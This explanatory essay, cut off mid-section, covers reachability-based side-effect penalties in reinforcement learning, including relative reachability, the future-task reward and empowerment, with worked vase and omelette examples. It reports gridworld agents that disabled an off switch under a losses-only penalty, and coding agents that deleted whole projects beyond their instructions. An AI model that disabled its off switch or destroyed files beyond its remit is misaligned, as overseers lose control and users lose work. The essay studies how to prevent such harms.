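# Treating every state as an equally likely future goal in side-effect penalties

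## What problem are reachability penalties meant to solve?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. Reachability penalties are one way to discourage side effects. They lower the agent's reward when its actions make states of the environment harder or impossible to reach afterwards. DeepMind researchers published the two versions most relevant here, relative reachability in 2018 and the future-task reward in 2020. Both give every possible state the same weight, as if each were equally likely to be the next thing somebody wants.

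The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going round takes longer and an intact vase earns it nothing. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible disruption in advance. The problem gets worse in larger environments, because an agent that maximizes a reward for one small part of the environment may wreck the rest for even a tiny advantage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test environments for such problems, says that designers need a general heuristic against side effects, above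 all those that are hard or impossible to reverse.

The usual argument for penalizing change in general is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help, even though some accidental changes are harmless and a few are welcome. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe this using a reward with two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat everything else. Designers can usually write down most of the task part, and a penalty on change is a crude substitute for the other part.

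Some tasks require irreversible changes, though. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, compare the vase example with a robot that has to make an omelette. A broken egg is as permanent as a broken vase, but the first robot can avoid the vase by taking a little longer, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, gives a plain-language account of the work that defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. Breaking an egg is therefore a side effect when the box-carrying robot treads on it, but not when a robot is making an omelette.

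The problem also occurs in real systems. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents (language models that write and run programs on a user's machine) misusing files they could access. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% described harm that was partly or wholly unrecoverable, and another 29% described harm that took substantial effort to repair. Reachability penalties come from an older and much simpler setting, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, still cites them as the form that side-effect avoidance takes in reinforcement learning.

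### The agent and its world

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, a complete configuration that includes where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The agent chooses an *action*, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over actions for each state. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

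That total usually involves a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the value of time. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $γ^t$. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 is worth about 45 if it is ten steps away and about 18 if it is a hundred steps away. So discounting alone gives the box-carrying robot a reason to take the quickest route, which goes through the vase.

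In most of the environments in this literature, the agent can do nothing for a step (a "noop") while the rest of the world carries on. Researchers can use this action to ask what would have happened without the agent. In a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time, doing nothing means staying put. It is much less clear what doing nothing means for a car already moving at speed.

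### Putting a price on change

Most side-effect penalties share one form. At time $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t) - \beta\, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

where $r(s_t)$ is the task reward in the current state $s_t$, and $s'_t$ is a baseline state, for instance the one in which the agent started or the one that would exist had it done nothing. The deviation $d$ measures how much worse the current state is than the baseline, in whatever sense the designer has chosen. The penalty weight β sets how much a unit of deviation costs in units of reward.

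The same β can make the robot avoid the vase and still let the cook break eggs. Suppose that finishing either task gives a reward of 50, each step subtracts 1, the detour round the vase takes two extra steps, and a broken vase and a broken egg both give $d = 1$. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that the penalty is applied once, at the end. The robot with the box saves 2 by going through the vase but loses β, so it goes round whenever β is above 2. The cook gains 50, minus a few for the steps, by breaking an egg and also loses β, so it makes the omelette as long as β is somewhat below 50. Any β between those limits, such as 10, gives the right behaviour in both rooms.

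The formula has no term for whether a side effect is necessary. It penalizes breaking the vase and breaking the eggs equally, and the agent accepts the penalty when avoiding it would lose more reward. The agent therefore avoids side effects that it can avoid with little loss of reward, which are usually, but not always, the unnecessary ones. With β = 10, a robot would leave the eggs alone if the omelette earned a reward of only 5, and it would break the vase if the detour took twenty steps. Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty because the obvious alternative, a hard constraint, is worse. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

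Choosing β is harder than the example suggests. Lindner and colleagues explain that if β is too small, the penalty does not prevent the damage, and if it is too large, the agent cannot do its job. A common procedure is to start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. But the range of good values can be very narrow, and a designer who lowers β in fixed steps may skip it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. The range was wide in the calculation above because the omelette was worth so much more than the detour, but a wide range is not guaranteed in real tasks.

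### The ability to go back

We still have to define $d$, which is most of the difficulty. Whether a change can be undone seems to be what matters. The obvious measure, some distance between the current state and the baseline, such as how far objects have moved, doesn't capture this. It would penalize moving a chair across the room, which anyone could reverse, more than breaking a vase where it stood.

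Researchers had this idea before anyone applied it to side effects such as broken vases. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, wanted robots to experiment without wrecking themselves, as a novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely. They restricted the agent to policies that let it return to its home state with at least a chosen probability if it was recalled at a random moment. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to reset the environment. Before the agent takes an action, the algorithm checks the second policy's estimate of how well it could reset the environment afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the agent abandons the attempt and goes back. In a small gridworld, a stricter threshold for this check cut the number of manual resets by 78% without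 increasing the number of steps the agent needed to learn the task.

Both methods block actions outright. To turn the same idea into a price, one needs a number for how easily the agent can get from one state to another. This number is the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that an agent following policy π takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and it is infinite if the agent never arrives. The reachability discount γ_r, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the result for each step of delay. Since luck may affect the journey, the formula takes the expected value, and since the question is what the agent *could* do, it takes the best policy available. The result is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. (With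 γ_r equal to 1 delay stops mattering, and reachability becomes simply the highest probability of ever arriving.)

Suppose γ_r = 0.9, and let $y$ be the state in which the robot stands at the window and the vase is whole. If the robot is three steps from the window and has not touched the vase, the reachability of $y$ is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it breaks the vase and no repair is possible, the reachability drops to 0. If the robot has glue and a perfect repair takes twenty steps, reaching $y$ takes twenty-three steps, so its reachability is 0.9²³, or about 0.09. If the repair works only half the time and a failed attempt ruins the vase for good, the reachability halves to about 0.04. Krakovna gave essentially this answer to the objection about mending on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, saying that a vase that takes time to fix leaves the intact-vase states less reachable than if the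 robot had gone around it.

With this definition, the older idea can be written as a *reversibility reward*, which gives the agent β times $R(s_t; s_0)$, the reachability of the starting state $s_0$ from the current state. Up to a constant, this is equivalent to penalizing the deviation $d = 1 - R(s_t; s_0)$. In the room with the vase, a robot that goes around the vase can carry the box back and return to its starting position, so it keeps most of the reward, while a robot that breaks the vase loses all of it.

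This penalty fails in the kitchen example. Once the cook breaks the first egg, the starting state, with its full box of eggs, can never be reached again, so its reachability falls to 0 and the deviation rises to its maximum of 1. Suppose the cook can now save two steps by leaving a cloth on the lit stove. If the kitchen burns down, the reachability of the starting state is still 0 and the deviation is still 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire earn the agent the same reversibility reward. A larger β does not help, because it multiplies the same deviation in both cases. In her plain-language account, Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect", after the dieter's reasoning that one biscuit has already spoiled the day.

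Most useful work consumes materials or changes something permanently. The reversibility reward stops working at the first such unavoidable loss, even though much may remain to protect. A better measure would penalize greater damage more heavily, a property that Krakovna's slides for a talk, *Measuring side effects*, list as "granularity".

The reversibility reward depends only on how reachable the starting state is. Once the agent can no longer return there, the penalty cannot grow, so a broken egg and a fire are penalized equally even though they leave the agent with very different possibilities. After the egg breaks, the agent can no longer reach any state in which that egg is whole, but it can still hang up the pans, lay the table or boil the other eggs, none of which it can do after the fire. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline,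 and so penalizes the fire more.

To average over all states, a designer has to decide how much each one matters. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Someone may want flowers in the vase, for example. Nobody can tell the agent in advance which arrangement of the room the later task will require, so the method counts every state the agent has put out of reach and weights them all equally.

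## How does relative reachability count the states an agent has put out of reach?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the retitled 2019 revision of their first paper on relative reachability, define the deviation as

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are again the current state and the baseline, and $|S|$ is the number of states in the set $S$ of all states. For each state $s$, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the current state. A positive result is a loss of reachability, and the maximum sets any gain to zero. Adding up the losses and dividing by $|S|$ gives the average loss per state.

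In a deterministic environment without discounting (γ_r = 1), every reachability is either 1 or 0. The deviation is then the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but now cannot. With randomness or discounting, a state can also count as partly lost.

The factor $1/|S|$ gives every state equal weight, whether it is a tidy room or a room with the chairs stacked on the table. In the first version of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues added up the losses without this factor. The sum also weights states equally, but it makes the penalty depend on the size of the environment. A room with one vase, either whole or broken, has two states, and breaking the vase makes one of them unreachable. With nine more vases, the room has 1,024 states, and breaking the same vase makes 512 unreachable. The average loss is 1/2 in both rooms, but a designer using the sum would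 have to choose a new β for each.

Relative reachability cuts gains to zero for two reasons. If gains offset losses, the agent could break a vase and make up for it by unlocking a cupboard that opened up as many states as breaking the vase had closed off. If gains added to the penalty, the agent would be penalized for rescuing things. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase is broken in the baseline, and a symmetric distance between states penalizes the rescue as heavily as breaking a vase that was safe. Relative reachability without discounting gives the rescue no penalty, because the agent can still reach the state with the broken vase and has lost nothing.

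Ignoring gains in what the agent can reach can also lead to bad behavior. In one gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With doing nothing as the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. This is probably because staying switched on only adds to what the agent can reach. They point out, though, that penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

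### From two vases to a hundred

An appendix to the paper gives the example of a room with two vases. The agent can break each vase but cannot repair it, so there are four states. The table shows which states the agent can reach after breaking vase 1, and which it could have reached from two possible baselines.

| State | From the baseline "both whole" | From the baseline "only vase 2 broken" | From the current state, "only vase 1 broken" |
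|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | yes | no | no |
| Only vase 1 broken | yes | no | yes |
| Only vase 2 broken | yes | yes | no |
| Both broken | yes | yes | yes |

Compared with the intact room, the agent has lost two of the four states, so the deviation is 1/2. The other baseline might apply if vase 2 was about to fall and the agent, while catching it, knocked over vase 1. Only one state reachable from this baseline is now out of reach, the one in which only vase 2 is broken, so the deviation is 1/4. The agent has also gained a state, the one it is in, but the maximum sets that gain to zero.

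The same counting works for any number of vases. If there are $n$ of them, each either whole or broken, the room has $2^n$ states, and all of them are reachable while every vase is whole. Once the agent has broken $k$ vases, it can reach only the states in which those $k$ are broken. The other $n-k$ can still go either way, which leaves $2^{n-k}$ states. The deviation from the intact room is therefore

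$$d = \frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

Breaking the first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8. The total penalty is 0.999 for ten broken vases and just under 1 for a hundred, which is less than twice the penalty for one.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that, unlike the reversibility reward, keeps growing with the damage, so they required each further irreversible action to increase the deviation. Relative reachability meets that requirement, but they set no minimum for the increase, and here each irreversible action adds half as much as the one before.

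Each broken vase puts half as many new states out of reach as the one before, because the losses overlap. Half of all states have vase 2 whole, but half of those also have vase 1 whole, and the agent lost them when it broke vase 1. Of the states in which the tenth vase is whole, 511 out of every 512 also have at least one of the first nine whole, so an agent that has broken those nine has already lost them.

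This can lead the agent to break several vases when it would have gone round one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the robot with the box, that β is 10, the penalty applies once at the end, and going round a vase reduces the reward by 2. With one vase in the way, breaking it saves 2 but brings a penalty of 5, so the robot goes round. With five vases in the way, breaking them all saves 10 and brings a penalty of about 9.7, so the robot does best to walk through all five. The reward saved grows with every vase broken, but the total penalty can never exceed β, however much there is to break.

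Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, turned the two-vase example into a test in his blog post *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*. An agent that has already knocked over one vase should still go round the other instead of "failing with abandon". Filan wrote that every method he knew of passed. With the numbers above, relative reachability passes because breaking the second vase adds 2.5 to the penalty, while going round it reduces the reward by only 2. It would fail after two breakages, because breaking a third vase would add only 1.25.

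The kitchen has the same problem, since an egg, like a vase, is either whole or broken. Making an omelette with three eggs puts 7/8 of the states out of reach. If the kitchen then burns down, the agent can lose at most the remaining 1/8, which adds no more than 1.25 to the penalty when β is 10. Leaving the cloth on the stove saves the agent two steps, which outweighs that penalty, so it leaves the cloth there. A larger β can help here, as it could not with the reversibility reward, but each further egg doubles the β required. With five eggs, β would have to be above 64 to make the fire worth avoiding. At that weight, breaking the eggs would add about 62 to the penalty, more than the reward of 50 for the omelette, so the agent would not cook.

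Objects with more possible positions make the penalty level off sooner. Suppose each vase can be broken or stand whole on any of nine shelves of its own, which makes ten possibilities. Breaking one vase then puts 9/10 of all states out of reach, and breaking a second adds only 9/100. Weighting every state equally therefore gives more weight to an object that can be in many places than to one fixed to the wall, because the movable object accounts for more of the states.

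### Why the number of options is not enough

A simpler penalty would compare how many states the agent can reach with how many it could have reached from the baseline. This is close to penalizing a fall in *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Empowerment is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state, meaning how much one could learn about that state from the actions. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani show that when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

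*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the result with a short proof. The starting state and the actions determine the final state, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about where the agent will end up. That uncertainty is at most the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The agent reaches this limit by choosing with equal probability among action sequences, one for each reachable state. Empowerment therefore also treats all reachable states alike, but unlike relative reachability, it depends only on how many there are.

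Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead. The agent may be able to do as many things with the vase as it could have done with the sushi. Its empowerment would then be unchanged, and a penalty on falls in empowerment would be zero, even though the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi. (The paper's phrase "destroying the vase" is evidently a slip for destroying the sushi.) Relative reachability counts each lost sushi state and ignores the new vase states. The two measures also differ in the two-vase room. The agent that saved vase 2 and broke vase 1 can reach two states, the same number as from the baseline, so its empowerment has not fallen, but its relative reachability penalty is 1/4.

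In the room with a hundred vases, however, a fall in empowerment is the better measure of the damage. If we use logarithms to base 2 and give the agent enough time to reach any state it can, its empowerment in the intact room is 100. Each breakage halves the number of reachable states and so lowers empowerment by 1, which makes the penalty for breaking all hundred vases a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. The relative reachability penalty levels off because it measures each loss as a share of all states, including those the agent lost long ago, and not merely because it counts states.

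Krakovna and colleagues also objected that an agent maximizing empowerment would have a reason to stop irreversible events that other people cause, and that empowerment does not account for how long it takes to reach a state. They did not see how to define a penalty based on empowerment that would avoid these problems.

### What else a designer could compare

Relative reachability belongs to a wider family that Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

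$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The designer first chooses the sources of value $x$, the things the agent should preserve. $V_x$ measures how well placed a state is with respect to each source, and the weight $w_x$ sets how much that source matters. The summary function $f$ turns the difference between the baseline and the current state into a penalty. In relative reachability, the sources are the states themselves, $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$, every weight is $1/|S|$, and $f$ counts only losses. A related measure, attainable utility, uses a set of reward functions as its sources, also with equal weights. Its $f$ is the absolute difference, so it penalizes gains too. Lindner and colleagues describe the wider family of measures as a way to measure an agent's impact through different kinds of value "instead of just counting states".

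A designer can change any of these parts without changing the others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest unequal weights, since people often care far more about being able to reach some states than others, and they propose learning the weights from human feedback. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that likelier future tasks could have higher weights. She was unsure whether this would be necessary if the description of each state already left out details that don't matter to people, such as the exact position of every molecule in a vase.

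Krakovna mentioned in the same interview that one can measure the reachability of a set of states instead of a single state. This can stop the penalty from levelling off, even if the weights stay equal. In the room with $n$ vases, let the first set contain all states in which vase 1 is whole, the second all states in which vase 2 is whole, and so on, each with weight $1/n$. The penalty for breaking $k$ vases is then $k/n$, so the last vase adds as much as the first. The original penalty levels off because it gives equal weight to every complete configuration of the room, and most configurations have many vases whole at once.

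The number of complete configurations also soon becomes too large for the exact method, which needs the reachability between every pair of states. Thirty vases give more than a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states instead, perhaps ones that the agent has learned to reach. Every state outside that set then has a weight of zero, so choosing the representatives is a way of choosing the weights. Similarly, an agent that is still exploring is not penalized for cutting off states it has not yet discovered.

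## Why treat every state as an equally likely future task?

Relative reachability weights all states equally because it takes a plain average. Krakovna said on AXRP that the formula had seemed intuitively right to her but "a bit ad hoc". In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a similar measure from the idea that people may later want another task done in the same environment. In that derivation, 1/|S| is the probability that a given state is what somebody asks for next.

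Krakovna said in the interview that if nobody were going to use the room again, it wouldn't matter whether the vase broke. A designer who accepts this needs to define the possible future tasks instead of side effects. To keep the mathematics simple, Krakovna and colleagues consider just two tasks, the current one and an unknown one after it. Nobody resets the environment between them, so a vase the agent breaks during the first task stays broken for the second.

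### How the reward works

The construction has to settle when the current task ends, what comes next and what the next task pays.

Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues at each step. Under this interpretation, the task is still running after $t$ steps with probability $γ^t$, which is also the factor that discounts a reward $t$ steps away. The task therefore ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, or 1% when γ is 0.99. It also ends whenever the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the square where it has to deliver the box.

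The method then draws a new task $i$ from a distribution $F$ over all possible goal states, with $F(i) = 1/|S|$. The new task starts wherever the agent happens to be and asks it to reach the goal state $g_i$. Arriving there pays 1 and every other state pays 0. If the best policy for reaching $g_i$ takes $N_i(s)$ steps from state $s$, the task is worth

$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

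This is the same as the reachability $R(s; g_i)$, except that relative reachability lets the designer choose the reachability discount γ_r separately, while here it has to equal the task discount γ.

At each step $T$ of the current task, the agent receives the task reward plus

$$\beta \cdot D(s_T) \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} F(i)\, R(s_T; g_i)$$

The sum is the expected value of the next task if the current task ended now. $D(s_T)$ is the probability that the current task ends now, which is 1 if $s_T$ is terminal and 1 − γ otherwise.

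The factor $D$ makes the total come out right. The agent discounts the reward at step $T$ by $γ^T$, so a non-terminal step counts for $γ^T(1-γ)$, which is exactly the probability that the task ends at that step. If the agent reaches a terminal state at step $K$, that step counts for $γ^K$, the probability that the task lasted so long. These weights add up to 1 for any $K$. Over a whole episode, then, the agent collects β times the value of the next task, averaged over the moments at which the current one might end. (A penalty charged in full at every step would grow with the length of the task and so reward haste.)

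If we ignore discounting, the sum in the room with two vases is 1 while both vases are whole and 1/2 after the agent breaks vase 1. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the reward added at the end of the task from β to β/2.

Krakovna and colleagues describe β as the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. Taken literally, that is something a designer could try to estimate. In practice, they choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task. One reviewer of their paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, worried that the agent would never use eggs for breakfast because it might need them for a cake later. Choosing β this way does let the agent make breakfast, but only because β is tuned to allow it. The argument from future tasks doesn't help determine how many eggs the agent should save.

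The same reviewer objected that the method needs the best policy for every possible goal, and asked why anyone who had all those policies would still worry about specifying rewards. I think the reviewer is confusing two kinds of knowledge.

A robot may know how to put the vase on any shelf, or how to break it on the floor, without knowing which outcome people would like. However, the exact method takes a lot of computation because it needs a value for every goal from every state.

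### Reversibility as a special case

The reversibility reward is the same formula with an $F$ that puts all the probability on one task, whose goal is the starting state $s_0$. The sum then reduces to $R(s_T; s_0)$. A designer who uses this reward is in effect assuming that the next task will always be to put everything back as it was.

The uniform distribution includes a request to restore the starting state among many others. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the future-task reward penalizes every side effect that the reversibility reward penalizes, but the size of the penalty can differ greatly. In a room with ten vases and 1,024 states, making only the starting state unreachable would lower the future-task sum by 1/1,024, whereas the reversibility reward would fall to zero. The future-task reward still protects the vases because irreversible actions seldom make just one state unreachable;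 breaking a single vase, for example, makes 512 unreachable.

Another NeurIPS reviewer thought reversibility would handle unforeseen damage better, because a robot walking through a museum would need a separate future task for each statue it should avoid. That would be true if a designer wrote the tasks by hand. But each goal state here is a complete configuration of the museum, so it specifies the condition of every statue. If each statue is either whole or broken, half of all goal states require any given statue to be whole. Ten goals drawn at random would include at least one of these 99.9% of the time.

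### Are single states enough?

People rarely specify every detail of the state they want. Someone who wants flowers in a vase usually doesn't care where the chairs are, so many states would satisfy the request. Krakovna and colleagues still expect single-state goals to cover a wide variety of future tasks, because complex tasks can often be broken down into simple ones. They point out that an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that involves both.

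If we ignore discounting, this reasoning is safe as long as the agent can still reach every state reachable from the baseline. The baseline is one of those states, so the agent can return to it and do whatever it could have done from there. That includes tasks with no single goal state, such as watering the plants every day.

Once the agent has lost something, the measure has to weigh one loss against another, and counting every state equally can give very different weights from counting the tasks people would set. Suppose that someone will later want flowers in a vase, and any vase will do. In the room with ten vases, breaking nine puts 99.8% of the goal states out of reach but leaves this request feasible. Breaking the tenth removes only another 1/1,024 of the goal states but makes the request impossible. With β = 10, the agent would lose about 0.01 for breaking that last vase.

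Giving a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 elsewhere also ignores any negative rewards along the way. If a state is one step away but that step carries a large negative reward, its discounted reachability is still very high. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem in the relative reachability paper and suggested adding a term to account for such negative rewards.

The same paper has an appendix with a looser kind of goal, meant for large environments in which the agent may get close to a state without ever reaching it exactly. It uses a distance δ between states and defines

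$$R_\delta(x;y) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^t\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(s_t,\,y)}\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state the agent is in $t$ steps after leaving $x$. An agent at $y$ earns 1 per step before weighting, and an agent in a similar state earns a little less. If δ is 0 at $y$ and infinite everywhere else, the formula gives ordinary reachability again. With a δ that ignores chairs, a request for flowers would no longer depend on where the chairs stood. But then somebody has to decide which differences between states matter, and the appeal of single states was that nobody had to.

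The reward functions in attainable utility can describe almost any task. Relative reachability corresponds to the case with one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, provided the agent cannot re-enter that state later in the episode.

A more recent proposal, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), defines a goal as a set of states. A person attains the goal by reaching any state in the set, and their power depends on the effective number of goals they can attain. "At least one vase is whole" could be a single goal, and breaking the tenth and last vase would then count as losing the whole goal.

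But giving every possible set equal weight would not work. The room with ten vases has 1,024 states but about $10^{308}$ sets of states. A randomly chosen set also contains roughly half of all states, so an agent with only ten reachable states could still reach at least one state in all but about one in a thousand sets. The penalty would stay small until the agent could reach almost no states. A designer who uses sets therefore needs to know something about which ones people care about. This isn't necessary with single states, because the environment already defines them.

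### Waiting for the reference agent

In the version described so far, the agent gets more reward when more future tasks remain possible, regardless of what would have ended them. If a diner is about to eat some sushi, the agent gains by taking the dish away, because eating it would make every future task involving that sushi impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a baseline to filter out tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

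Suppose the agent is in state $s_T$ after $T$ steps. The method computes the state $s'_T$ that a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached in $T$ steps from the same start. It then samples a goal state, which two hypothetical agents each try to reach by the best available route. One starts from $s_T$, and the other, the *reference agent*, starts from $s'_T$. The first to arrive waits for the other, and the task gives a reward of 1 only when both are there.

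If the agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, payment comes after $\max(n, n')$ steps. In a deterministic world the task is therefore worth

$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\big)$$

which is the smaller of the two reachabilities. With γ = 0.9, an agent three steps from the goal would get 0.73 on its own, but only 0.59 if the reference agent is five steps away. If the diner would have eaten the sushi, the reference agent can never complete a task that requires it, and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Since the agent can never earn more than it would have by following the baseline, it has no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its task.

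### The identity linking the two methods

The version with a baseline turns out to be relative reachability in a different form, as long as the world is deterministic. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed this in a few lines. Write $s$ for the current state, $s'$ for the baseline and $g$ for a goal state drawn at random, and let γ_r equal γ. The expected value of the future task is

$$
\begin{aligned}
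V(s,s') &= \mathbb{E}_g\big[\gamma^{\max(n,n')}\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_g\big[\min(R(s;g),\, R(s';g))\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_g\big[R(s';g) - \max(R(s';g) - R(s;g),\, 0)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_g\big[R(s';g)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[\max(R(s';g) - R(s;g),\, 0)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_g\big[R(s';g)\big] - d(s;s')
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line restates the waiting rule. The third rewrites the smaller of the agent's reachability and the baseline reachability as the baseline minus the agent's shortfall from it. The shortfall is zero if the agent can reach the goal at least as easily as the reference agent. The fourth line splits the expectation in two. In the last line, $d$ is relative reachability, because an expectation over equally likely goals is an average with weights 1/|S|.

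We can check this in the room with two vases, where the agent has broken vase 1 and both vases are whole in the baseline. Without discounting, the baseline can reach all four states, so its expected reachability is 1. Relative reachability is 1/2. Two of the four goals are reachable by both the agent and the reference agent, so the future task is worth 1/2, which equals 1 − 1/2. The table also includes the other baseline from the earlier example and the values for γ = 0.9 when breaking a vase takes one step.

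| Baseline | γ | Expected reachability from the baseline | Relative reachability | Value of the future task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both whole | 0.9 | 0.9025 | 0.475 | 0.4275 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Expected reachability from the baseline depends only on the baseline state $s'$. If the baseline is the starting state or inaction, the agent can't change this term, so raising the value of the future task at a given step lowers relative reachability by the same amount. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent's actions affect later baselines, so the term is no longer constant.

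The identity also explains why relative reachability cuts off gains at zero. Without the reference agent, the value of the future task is the agent's own expected reachability, so gains can make up for losses, as in the earlier example of the broken vase and the unlocked cupboard. When the agent has to wait for the reference agent, it gets no extra reward for reaching a state sooner than the baseline would allow, which has the same effect as setting gains to zero.

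Rohin Shah, who told readers of his *Alignment Newsletter* that he had just joined DeepMind, wrote that the paper gave measures of this kind a somewhat more principled basis and that it was encouraging to see results similar to earlier ones. Krakovna told AXRP that she also found the agreement reassuring. This agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because the argument from future tasks does not by itself lead to relative reachability. The match depends on the waiting rule, which Krakovna and colleagues added to stop the agent from interfering with other people.

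The match also fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the vase was already broken at the start, a repair works half the time, and a failed repair ruins the vase for good. If the agent has done nothing, its state is the same as the baseline and relative reachability is 0. The goal of a whole vase has a reachability of 1/2 from both states, so the identity would give a value of 1/2. But the future task gives a reward only if both imagined repairs succeed. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula treats the two attempts as independent, which makes the value 1/4.

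### The weights need not be equal

Shah's derivation uses the uniform distribution only in its last line, and only to match the 1/|S| in the usual definition of relative reachability. The earlier steps treat each goal separately. If relative reachability instead weights the loss for each goal $g$ by $F(g)$, the identity holds for any distribution $F$.

Suppose people in the room with two vases mostly want flowers in vase 1. Let each of the two states in which vase 1 is whole have a probability of 0.4 of being the future goal, and each of the other two a probability of 0.1. Starting from the intact room and ignoring discounting, breaking vase 1 makes goals with a total probability of 0.8 unreachable, so the future task is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Breaking vase 2 makes goals with a total probability of 0.5 unreachable, so the future task is worth 0.5. Under equal weights, breaking either vase would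 reduce the value by 0.5.

The derivation therefore justifies reading the weights as probabilities, but not making them equal. Krakovna and colleagues call the uniform distribution a simple choice and leave open whether another would be better. Read literally, equal weights mean the next person to use the room is as likely to want both vases broken as both whole.

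## How does discounting change what equal weights mean?

Equal weights make every state equally likely to be the next request, but states don't contribute equally to the penalty, because discounting shrinks a state's reachability with every step the agent needs to get there. When discounting is strong, losing access to half of a large environment can add little more to the penalty than losing access to a small corner of it.

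The task discount γ applies to what actually happens to the agent, while a separate reachability discount γ_r applies only to the hypothetical paths used to compute the penalty. With relative reachability, an agent that plans far ahead (γ = 0.99) can have γ_r = 1, so that delaying later tasks adds nothing to the penalty, or γ_r = 0.9, so that even short delays increase it.

The future-task reward uses γ to set both how much delay reduces the value of later tasks and how long the current task is assumed to last. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for agents that computed the reward exactly and 0.95 for agents that estimated it with a neural network. A state fifty steps away therefore had a reachability of 0.61 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. A designer who raises γ to make later tasks less sensitive to delay also changes the assumed length of the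 current task.

### The limit without discounting

In their first paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability tends to the highest probability of ever arriving as γ_r tends to 1:

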